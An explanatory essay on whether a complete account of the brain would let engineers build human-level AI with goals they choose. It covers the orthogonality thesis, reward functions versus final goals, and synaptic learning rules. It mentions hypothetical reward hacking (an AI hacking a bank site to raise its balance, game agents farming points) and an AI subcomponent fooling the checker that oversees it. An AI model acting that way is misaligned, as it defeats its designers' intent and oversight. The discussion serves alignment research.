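# Would understanding the brain let us build human-level AI with goals we choose?

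## The claim, its terms and the steps it depends on

One long-run ambition of neuroscience is an account of the brain complete enough to explain how people perceive, learn and decide. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think engineers could use such an account to build an artificial system with the abilities of a capable person, because they would know what the brain's circuits compute and how experience changes them. They think engineers would also know where a person's motives come from, so they could leave those out and put in others.

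The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that the human brain is a physical object that does science and runs companies. Matter can therefore be generally intelligent, and the brain's workings must explain how. Kindness and honesty also have causes in the brain. An engineer with a complete account of both sets of causes could reproduce the intelligence and then decide which motives to build in.

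Cameron Berg gave a careful version of the claim in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021), which explained the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Berg was writing for people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want. Berg argued that a comprehensive understanding of the brain's algorithms must contain a recipe for a general intelligence "at least as aligned to our values as the typical human brain". The brain is the best example anyone has of a physical system with both general intelligence and a real attachment to human values, so a full description of how it works is also a description of how to get both. Berg knew of no other set of algorithms with the same guarantee.

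The standard here is modest. When a commenter objected that humans are not very safe for other humans, Berg denied having called the brain a totally aligned intelligence and stood by the sentence about the typical human. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) concede in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience could do for safe AI, that typical humans fight wars, favour their own and fall for manipulation. They recommend copying only selected properties of the brain. Berg also promises only values like ours. The popular form of the claim, that engineers could install any values they like, goes much further.

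### Neurons, rewards and goals

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when the input is strong enough. Pulses influence other neurons at junctions called synapses, some of which have a stronger effect than others. According to most accounts, the brain learns by changing the strengths of its synapses in response to experience, though Byrnes (revised 2026) notes in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 3. Two Subsystems* that this is controversial. The learning rule is the procedure that determines how experience changes these strengths.

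The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, reflexes and other functions an animal needs from birth. The hypothalamus, a small structure just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones and takes part in mating and social contact. In Byrnes's view, the cortex and most of the rest of the brain learn their content within a lifetime, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that train them.

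The terms in that picture come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Berg's example is an agent in a maze. A reward function gives the agent +10 when it reaches the end. As the agent wanders, it builds a world model, in this case a map of the maze. Its value function estimates how good each choice is, perhaps +5 for turning left at a certain junction and −5 for turning right, and a planner uses these estimates to produce a route. The designer fixes the reward function in advance, and the agent has to learn everything else.

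The value function estimates all the reward still to come. In the usual notation, the quantity it tries to estimate is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the present situation, E means the average over what might happen, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from the next moves, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the end of the maze lies three moves away along a sure path, nothing on the way earns any reward, and γ is 0.9. The value of the agent's position is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. The agent does not know this. It starts with a guess, corrects the guess from experience, and meanwhile acts on whatever estimate it has, right or wrong.

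Reinforcement learning in which the agent plans with a model it has learned is called model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes says in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the brain uses a form of it that nobody has invented yet.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who saves money to pay for a child's operation wants the money as a means and the child's health as an end. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing a final goal from a reward function, and the two are easy to confuse. The reward function is the scoring that shapes the learner, while the final goal is whatever the learner ends up pursuing for its own sake. Byrnes makes the same distinction within the brain. An innate drive is part of the scoring, whereas an explicit wish grows out of innate drives and learned concepts together. The wish to get out of debt, for example, requires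 the concept of debt, which is learned and not encoded in genes.

Human-level AI means an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

### Three routes and what each needs to know

How much brain science matters depends on how engineers build the AI. Eth (2017) compared three routes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. To build AI from scratch, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. Brain-like AI, which Eth calls neuromorphic, copies key features of the brain's design without reproducing any individual brain. In brain emulation, engineers scan a particular person's brain, convert the scan into a model and run it on a computer, so that the result thinks much as that person does.

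Eth expects brain-like AI to need more conceptual understanding than emulation does, but less understanding of detail. Someone could therefore have a perfect emulation and little idea why it works.

Eth also drew a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain, with brain-like AI at the lowest point. Such AI would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align with any given values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits from the person scanned. Eth takes this low point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The curve isn't based on measurements, and it assumes that engineers would borrow from the brain without fully understanding what they had borrowed. Supporters of the claim assume that engineers would have a complete account of the brain, which would let them understand the messy design and add the missing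 compassion. Both could be right at different times. If engineers could copy how the brain learns before neuroscience could explain its motives, the AI they built then would be at the lowest point of Eth's curve.

A complete account of the brain could mean different things. Neuroscientists often distinguish three levels, following the vision researcher David Marr: the task a system is solving, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. A connectome, the full map of neurons and their connections, belongs to the physical level. Berg's claim concerns the algorithm. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any one level is enough for AI safety. Simulating all the biophysics is probably many years off and would waste a great deal of computing power, but modeling only the algorithms could miss details that matter, and it is very hard to know in advance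 which ones do.

### Two meanings of "chosen goals"

A designer might try to build an AI that pursues a specific aim the designer has chosen. In *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety 12. Two Paths Forward*, Byrnes calls the result a "controlled AGI". His examples of such aims include designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects and doing whatever the user asks.

The alternative is to work out the innate drives behind human sympathy, guilt and fairness, edit them, and install them in the AI. Byrnes calls this "social-instinct AGI" and would want to leave out whatever produces rage, schadenfreude and the lust for power. The designer would choose the drives, not the final goals, and expect the drives to develop into acceptable goals with suitable experience, as they do in a fair number of humans.

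The plan based on human social drives has more evidence behind it, because decent people exist and so those drives can evidently lead to decent goals. Nature contains no example of an intelligence whose goals were written by a designer, and Byrnes accepts that a controlled AGI may be impossible. He is somewhat more hopeful about social drives, but thinks researchers should pursue both plans for now because methods from one could help with the other.

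Berg's argument is a case of editing human drives. *Alignment via Prosocial Brain Algorithms*, a follow-up post by Berg, proposes collecting the best computational models of human prosocial behaviour and building refined versions of those algorithms into an AI. Berg admits that the refining may be awkward, because an AI able to love its neighbour might for the same reason be able to hate the neighbour's killer. This approach does at least start from algorithms that human brains already use. If the designer wants a goal that no human has ever had, human brains no longer provide a working example.

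### Why the goals half now matters more

The claim is that understanding the brain would let us build human-level AI and also choose its goals. The first part is already dated, since by late 2026 AI systems do expert-level work in mathematics and programming, and nobody built them from a model of the brain. Brain research did guide some earlier work. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone recalls that DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 drew on the way the brain rehearses past experience and on theories of how dopamine drives learning. But he writes that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, "owes little to the brain". He thinks AI has largely mastered network designs and learning rules, and that researchers may still learn from neuroscience about training signals, the scores that determine what a learner learns. Byrnes expects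 language models to fall short of true general intelligence and brain-like designs to take over. If he is right, brain science could still matter for capability. But in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain-Like AGI*, he thinks it likely that researchers will learn to build powerful brain-like AI while still not knowing how to give it prosocial motives.

### The six steps

To get from a complete account of the brain to a human-level AI with chosen goals, all of the following have to hold.

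1. Neuroscience can deliver an accurate model of the brain's circuits and learning mechanisms.
2. Engineers can work out from that model what makes brains capable.
3. They can separate the capability from human motives.
4. A designer can write a reward function to replace the human one.
5. Training on the new reward function produces an AI with the final goal the designer intended.
6. The goal lasts as the AI goes on learning, grows more capable and meets new situations.

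The model in step 1 does not exist yet, and some of the gaps are basic. Artificial networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection a little in whatever direction reduces the error. Xaq Pitkow, a theoretical neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that the brain does not do this, though it may do something close. Nobody knows what approximations and constraints are involved, because nobody can measure them yet. Step 2 could fail even with those measurements, because engineers might simulate a brain neuron for neuron and still not know which of its features they could safely drop.

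*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) supports step 3 with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Byrnes makes a narrower case about brains. He grants that intelligence probably needs some innate drives, such as curiosity and perhaps a pull towards human speech and faces, at least early in training. He considers social drives dispensable, because high-functioning sociopaths master science and carry out elaborate plans with social drives very unlike most people's. This evidence is only suggestive, since part of it rests on a couple of people he has known. He also thinks that sociopaths do have some social drives, so the example supports only the weaker claim that intelligence is possible with unusual social drives, rather than with none.

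Even if the separation works, an AI that gets things done needs a source of motivation, and somebody has to design it. Byrnes attributes to Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, the argument that an AI modelled on the cortex is harmless because a cortex on its own has no goals. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone has no goals, but replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex.

In one sense step 4 is trivially true. Any brain-like AI would have what Byrnes's preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* calls a "reward function slot" in its source code, and programmers could fill it with anything. For example, a few lines of code could reward a rising bank balance. Byrnes thinks such an AI would work well until it became competent enough to notice that borrowing money or hacking the bank's website also raises the balance. The designer wanted something narrower but did not manage to specify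 it in the code. Byrnes also says that no one knows how to write the code for a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants.

Step 5 is a separate problem, because the AI acts on what it has learned about reward and may have learned the wrong thing. Berg reports four reasons why Byrnes considers some mismatch inevitable. Many different value functions fit the same history of rewards. The value function and the reward function take in different information. Credit assignment, the process of working out what led to a reward, makes mistakes. And a reward function may contain conflicting goals, with unpredictable results. In the comments on Berg's essay, Byrnes gives superstition as an example of mistaken credit assignment. Something good happens, the brain credits the wrong cause, and the person ends up liking something for no particular reason.

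The worry behind step 6 is that an AI keeps learning after release. Byrnes observes that parents can shape a child's conduct while the child lives at home, but the child then moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit it better. Designers' control over an AI's training environment is also temporary. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Berg's essay, raised a separate concern about greater ability. He suggested that human limitations may help make people moral, so a brain-like design could be trustworthy at human level but untrustworthy with ten times the resources. Byrnes answered that people with a rare gift for invention do not seem to have worse motives than anyone else. That is a fair reply, but a limited one, because those people are all still within the human range of ability.

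Only some versions of the claim need every step. An emulation works even if nobody understands it, and it starts with the goals of the person scanned, so it doesn't need step 2, and it needs a new reward function only if someone wants to change those goals. An AI with edited human drives needs a partial separation at step 3, enough to remove cruelty without damaging sympathy. At step 4, its designers have to find out how the existing drives work, which is hard, instead of inventing new ones. A brain-like AI with a goal the designer made up needs all six steps.

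## The argument that a human-level AI could be given almost any goal

A designer can choose an AI's goals only if high intelligence doesn't bring particular goals with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument that it doesn't. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. An extremely capable AI could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

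Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That skill helps with any goal, so you can infer little about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to become stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact there is and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming them.

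### Armstrong's version for human-level AI

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower claim about AIs that can do any task at least as well as an average human, or at least any task a person can do over the internet. He argues that if people can build such systems at all, there is "extremely little constraint" on the final goals those systems could have.

Armstrong excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. An agent that wanted this would probably never have become clever. The second kind is too complex to use. An agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks the goal. Human values are complicated, but human brains can hold them, so the second exclusion doesn't rule them out.

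Armstrong then gives four arguments, most of which don't depend on one another.

The first concerns AIs whose design includes a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected score:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's score. Suppose the agent has two plans. One will certainly make 10 paperclips and save nobody. The other makes no paperclips but has an even chance of saving 4 lives. If U counts paperclips, the first plan has the higher expected score, 10 to 0. If U counts lives saved, the second does, 2 to 0. The agent's predictions are the same in both cases, and the programmer has changed only U.

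Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true for an AI built this way. But neural networks and human beings don't work this way, so Armstrong drops the assumption for the remaining arguments. The case for brain-like AI also depends on those arguments, because the part its programmers could replace is a reward function, which only trains the agent and doesn't directly rank its options as a utility function does.

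The second argument starts from the range of human motives. People have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and some have enjoyed public torture. Armstrong thinks that if engineers can build human-level AI, they can build one with a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. This follows directly for an emulation of someone who had that goal. For other designs, Armstrong calls this a reasonable assumption, because evolution has already produced minds with these goals and engineers are likely to use the human mind as a model.

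Engineers could then go further by rewarding an AI with saintly motives for ever more saintly behaviour, or by running whole societies of AIs under unusual social pressures. Armstrong also imagines editing a goal directly. In his example, a charity worker is obsessed with saving the lives of people in distant countries, whom the worker never meets and doesn't want to meet, and "saving lives" is replaced with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". Armstrong admits that this is more speculative. The hope of choosing a brain-like AI's goals depends most on this kind of edit, but Armstrong doesn't explain how anyone would find the right part to change.

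The third argument uses threats. With a gun to your head, you might work hard at solving equations or walking dogs, whatever the gunman wanted, and you would be no less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the person threatened into one AI. A checking program measures progress towards the designer's goal and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if there isn't enough. This program can be simple because it only has to check whether the goal is being met. The rest of the AI can be any human-level system that values its own survival above everything else. A gentler version replaces the threat with pay, as in a company.

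Whether this AI has the designer's goal depends on what counts as having a goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the combined system could pass. But the threatened part still has survival as its only final goal, and fooling the checker would serve that goal just as well as doing the work would. Armstrong expects that a human-like worker would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, but the behavior of some hostages is weak support for designing an AI this way.

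The fourth argument is a list of ways to alter existing algorithms. Programmers could flip a few bits or add bugs, which would probably make the AI less intelligent but would also give it new goals. Evolution or other improvements could then restore the lost ability while undoing only some of the change in goals. Programmers could also build an "anti-agent" that aims only to frustrate somebody else's plans, even after that person has died, or combine agents with different goals and have them negotiate a joint objective. Armstrong concludes that with such methods people "can nearly certainly" build a human-level AI with any goal a human can comprehend.

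### A possible goal and a reachable one

These arguments make it very plausible that capable agents with almost any goal could exist. Anyone who denies this would have to name a goal that no capable agent could have, even if a rich society spent a million years trying to build such an agent. Armstrong reasonably finds it hard to believe that such a goal exists.

The thesis is that for nearly every goal, some possible program is intelligent and has that goal. It doesn't include a method engineers could use to build the program, or a test for which goal a finished program has. In one thought experiment, Armstrong imagines a being with impossibly large computing resources that designs a practical AI to serve its goals. If the being could succeed in principle, such an AI can exist, even though the being itself can't. But real engineers would have to design the AI without those resources.

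Armstrong says that a particular team will build the first AIs with particular methods, and that the team may fail to instil the goals it intends, or may instil them exactly and later realise they were the wrong ones. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that they will have to work carefully to instil them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent AI a chosen goal might not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Bostrom also expects a simple goal such as counting sand to be easier to build in than anything like human values.

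Readers often take the thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people go from "intelligence could go with any goal" to "intelligence tells us nothing about goals", and from there to the conclusion that AI will almost certainly be hostile. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the results show little beyond some confusion. Still, the post is right that hostile AI being possible doesn't make it likely. Nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, and if that is about as easy to build as any other kind, most AIs may be friendly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) words the thesis more carefully, saying that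 training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

Armstrong's third argument works only for goals that a program can easily measure. In a footnote, Armstrong mentions that measuring goals raises the symbol grounding problem (how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something outside it), but does not pursue it. This is fine for paperclips, which a camera can count, but it is a large omission for honesty or human welfare. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of buying a product. Even with a list of 24 criteria, nobody can say exactly how elegant or safe the product is, or whether sustainability should count for three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they use, and so can't write them down for a programmer.

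Engineers can partly avoid this difficulty with human-like goals, because they can copy a kind person without having to define kindness. So one argument covers goals that some human has had, and the other covers goals that a program can measure. Support is weakest for goals of neither kind. Byrnes's example of designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects is probably one of these, because no instrument measures catastrophic side effects in general, and probably no one has ever cared only about that project. In such cases, Armstrong's claim about any comprehensible goal depends on surgery or on tricks nobody has thought of yet.

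### Could reason itself dictate the goals?

Some philosophers doubt that a truly intelligent agent would keep a pointless goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept Bostrom's thesis for intelligence in the narrow sense of finding means to a given end. But human intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on ends. A person whose parents had raised them to care only about paperclips could think it over and decide to care about something else. An AI with all of a person's intellectual abilities should be able to do the same.

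Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could reflect on that goal, but doubts that it would change it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal, the AI needs a standard for comparing the two. Its goal is still to make paperclips when it makes this comparison, so it compares them by how many paperclips would result, and it usually keeps the goal it has.

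An AI's surroundings can give it a reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive switches to preserving ecosystems, but threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive switches because that produces more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use cases that depend on the agent's surroundings to separate two versions of the thesis. The cases refute the strong version, on which nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, but leave open the weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. The strong version is the useful one for designers, because they can't choose every environment their AI will meet.

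In his reply, Häggström assumes that an agent judges goals only by the goals it already has. If moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, an AI might discover those truths. Häggström points out that realism alone wouldn't defeat his argument. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it were true it would defeat most of his argument. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had also asked him why such a clever AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He finds this answer somewhat circular, because it depends on stable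 final goals being possible.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured moral internalism and about 45% rejected it. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung suspects that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the group that accepts both views could be fairly small.

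Dung also argues that the two views together wouldn't make an AI moral. Strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to behave well. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. They could say the same of an AI that explained perfectly why killing is wrong and then killed everyone. To rule out such an AI, a realist would have to show that intelligence is enough to produce genuine moral judgement, including the motivation, and internalism alone doesn't show this.

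Moral realism wouldn't help someone who wants to choose an AI's goals. As *Against Coercion* (2026) observes, if realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The AI might be very good, but its designers wouldn't have chosen its goals.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral rule from just the idea of acting for a purpose. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) applies his argument to AI. In outline, an agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. It can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so it must regard those as necessary goods and claim a right to them. But then it must accept that every other agent that acts for purposes has the same right. On this argument, an AI that denied the conclusion would contradict itself. Kornai thinks an error-free version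 would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle and, after minor repairs, proves that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalised. The paper doesn't set out to defend the premises, and an AI could reject one. For example, an AI whose goal is to count sand might agree that it needs freedom to count sand without claiming that anybody owes it that freedom. *Safety without alignment* (2023), which takes up Kornai's programme, describes much of its proposal as still a research plan.

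Kornai also points out that an AI might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, or might recognise them and live with the contradiction, as people often do. Even complete success would only rule out some of the worst behaviour. The AI would respect others' freedom and well-being, but its makers would still have to determine everything else it cared about.

An intermediate possibility, which Häggström credits to Armstrong, is that an AI's goals might drift as it reflects and eventually settle into one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. Designers could then choose only among those sets, and would have to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good one.

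### Do intelligence and motives vary independently in brains?

Armstrong introduces the thesis with a list of scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. The list shows that people of great intellectual ability can have very different characters, but not that ability and character are unrelated. In a summary of the 2024 paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Kornai mentions a negative correlation between IQ and crime.

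Armstrong's claim is compatible with correlations like these, because one brilliant murderer is enough to show that high intelligence and immoral goals can coexist. The correlations matter more to someone who plans to copy the brain's design and change its motives, since they might reflect a shared mechanism. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that the same capacity partly explains how people learn moral values and how they learn to notice what matters in a situation. If so, engineers might not be able to remove the moral part without damaging the rest. Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without caring about it, and adds that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI "but not in humans". That independence might not extend to brain-like AI, which would be artificial but would learn as humans do.

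Charlie Steiner suggested that human cognitive limits may also be part of the explanation. For example, people may learn to keep promises partly because nobody can get far alone. Every motive in Armstrong's survey of humanity developed in a brain with roughly the same limits on memory and attention, so we can't learn from the survey what motives the same design would develop without them. Even a human-level AI might lack some of those limits, since computers can store and copy information in ways that brains can't.

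Heylighen makes the broader objection that an AI that kept its knowledge separate from its values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and ordinary life offers far more options than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen argues that living things do this by using their values, which evolved together with their knowledge. Animals, for example, notice food and danger because those matter to them.

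This is a good argument against an AI that has only a goal and a planner, but it is weaker against an AI that learns. A chess program can learn which positions tend to lead to a win and ignore the rest, without having any human values. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates which situations lead to reward, and training with a new reward function would produce a new value function to match. Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge from the same texts. But as Dung notes, developers then train commercial language models by reinforcement learning, in which people choose what to reward.

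Dung points out that AI systems become excellent at collecting all sorts of rewards, including badly chosen ones. Some systems playing video games have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because that earned points. For a narrow task such as chess, nearly any reward seems to work if it isn't too rare. Nobody knows whether an equally wide variety of rewards could train an agent to handle the full range of difficult tasks in the real world. If only certain rewards can do that, designers will have to include them and can choose only goals compatible with them.

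## How synapses change when brains learn

A learning rule turns experience into altered connections, and without one a reward could not change an agent's later behaviour. Neuroscientists have found several learning rules in the brain, but they know much less about how those rules combine to produce a skill.

The oldest idea comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the synapse between them grows stronger. In its simplest form the rule is

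Δw = η × x × y

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, x is the activity of the neuron sending the signal, y is the activity of the neuron receiving it, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Both activities are present at the synapse itself, so a cell could follow this rule without any outside information.

Later experiments showed that the order of firing matters. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse typically gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires a few milliseconds after. This strengthens inputs that may have helped make the receiving neuron fire and weakens those that came too late to do so.

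Milliseconds are too short for most of what animals need to learn. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* points out that natural behaviour takes seconds to minutes. If a mouse turns a corner and finds food five seconds later, the useful synapses are the ones that were active at the corner. Many theorists therefore add a third factor to Hebb's two. In their models, activity leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and a later signal such as dopamine turns it into a lasting change.

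### Learning from a single event

The hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each one fires when the animal is in a particular spot, its place field. To study how these fields form, researchers recorded from cells in mice running laps on a treadmill. At first the cells had no place field. Some then had natural plateau potentials, which are surges of voltage in a cell's branches that last much longer than an ordinary pulse. The researchers triggered plateaus in other cells by injecting current. Afterwards the cells fired on every lap near the place where their plateaus had occurred. Natural fields formed after an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau, and artificial ones after about five.

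The cell's voltage began to rise almost four seconds before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred. Inputs that arrived several seconds before the plateau had grown stronger, even though the cell wasn't firing when they arrived. The fields were also wider if the mouse had run faster during the plateau lap. This is expected if the window has a fixed duration, since a mouse covers 30 cm in three seconds at 10 cm per second and 90 cm at 30 cm per second. If the window had lasted only a few hundredths of a second, speed would have made almost no difference.

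Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) found that it can also weaken synapses. They triggered plateaus in 24 cells that already had a place field. In most cases the field moved towards the place where the plateau was triggered and ended up about 20 cm from it, on a track of about 185 cm. Artificially changing the cell's voltage didn't change which synapses got stronger. In their modelling, the best explanation was that weak synapses strengthen and strong ones weaken, whether or not the receiving cell is firing. Hebb's rule can't produce this, because it depends on the receiving cell's activity.

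There is good evidence that the process causes place fields and isn't merely a by-product of the recording method. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and those cells came to represent the places. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that during ordinary learning, silent cells gained fields abruptly, in a single lap. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that altering the enzyme CaMKII in mice severely impaired this kind of plasticity.

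Researchers still do not know why a plateau occurs in one cell and not in its neighbour. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* mentions strong inputs, reduced inhibition and chemical signals that accompany new surroundings. These conditions help explain when learning happens, but not how the brain picks the cells whose changes will improve behaviour. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that researchers know many ways to change a connection, but do not understand "how those changes are orchestrated to actually produce efficient learning".

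### Why an early synapse can't tell what to do

Harnett is describing the credit assignment problem, which a very small network can illustrate. The network has one input, two middle neurons, A and B, and one output. The input has activity 1 and reaches A and B through connections of strength 0.5, so A and B each have activity 0.5. A excites the output through a connection of strength 1, and B inhibits it through a connection of strength −2. The output is

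(1 × 0.5) + (−2 × 0.5) = −0.5

Suppose the right answer was 0.5. The error, which is the right answer minus the output, is 1. How should the two early connections change?

Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, uses this formula for each early connection:

change = learning rate × error × downstream strength × input

With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection to A changes by 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or +0.1. The connection to B changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−2) × 1, or −0.2. The new strengths are 0.6 and 0.3, and the output becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which halves the error. If the network had raised both connections by 0.1, the output would have become 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, worse than before.

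The connection to B has to get weaker because B inhibits the output. But B's effect on the output depends on a different synapse, at the far end of the fibre that carries B's pulses away, and that information has no evident way to reach the synapse onto B. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Substances do travel back along nerve fibres, but far too slowly to carry such information, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016). The brain could instead send errors back through a second set of connections, but for exact backpropagation each of these would have to match the strength of its forward partner. Many brain areas are connected in both directions, but neuroscientists don't think the connections match that precisely.

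A brain could avoid the problem by trial and error, varying many connections at random and keeping the variations when the result is good. This works in a network with two early connections, but when millions vary at once, the effect of any single one is hard to detect, so learning becomes very slow.

Special wiring can make trial and error more efficient. Young songbirds learn their song by varying it, and *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* uses reconstructed bird neurons to simulate how this might work. One input to each neuron marks a 10-millisecond moment in the song, and another carries the variation the bird has just tried. If the variation signal follows the timing signal by about 15 milliseconds, the synapse becomes eligible for change. Dopamine then strengthens it if the song came out better than expected. Only a few synapses are therefore candidates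 for change for each moment of the song.

Mice can solve a harder version of the problem quickly. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, ten mice learned to control the speed of a moving reward port with the activity of a single neuron in the motor cortex. They improved markedly within the first 40 trials of a session, or about seven minutes. The mice had somehow learned to make that one neuron, out of the millions in their brains, more active.

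### Backpropagation with imprecise feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn from errors sent back through connections with fixed, random strengths, a method called feedback alignment. The feedback can be inaccurate as long as it pushes the network in roughly the right direction. In the small network above, backpropagation would use feedback strengths of 1 for A and −2 for B. If the strengths are 0.5 and −0.3 instead, the early connections change by +0.05 and −0.03, and the output improves from −0.5 to −0.39. If the strength for B were +0.3, the output would get slightly worse, moving to −0.51.

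There is no reason to expect random feedback to carry useful error signals at first. During training, though, the feedback changes the early connections, which changes the activity of the middle neurons, and that activity affects how the later connections change. Over time the later connections come to resemble the feedback connections, so the feedback starts to carry useful error signals.

On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment got 2.1% wrong and backpropagation 2.4%. Feedback alignment still matched backpropagation after the researchers removed half the connections at random. These results took away one of the main reasons for thinking brains couldn't use anything like backpropagation.

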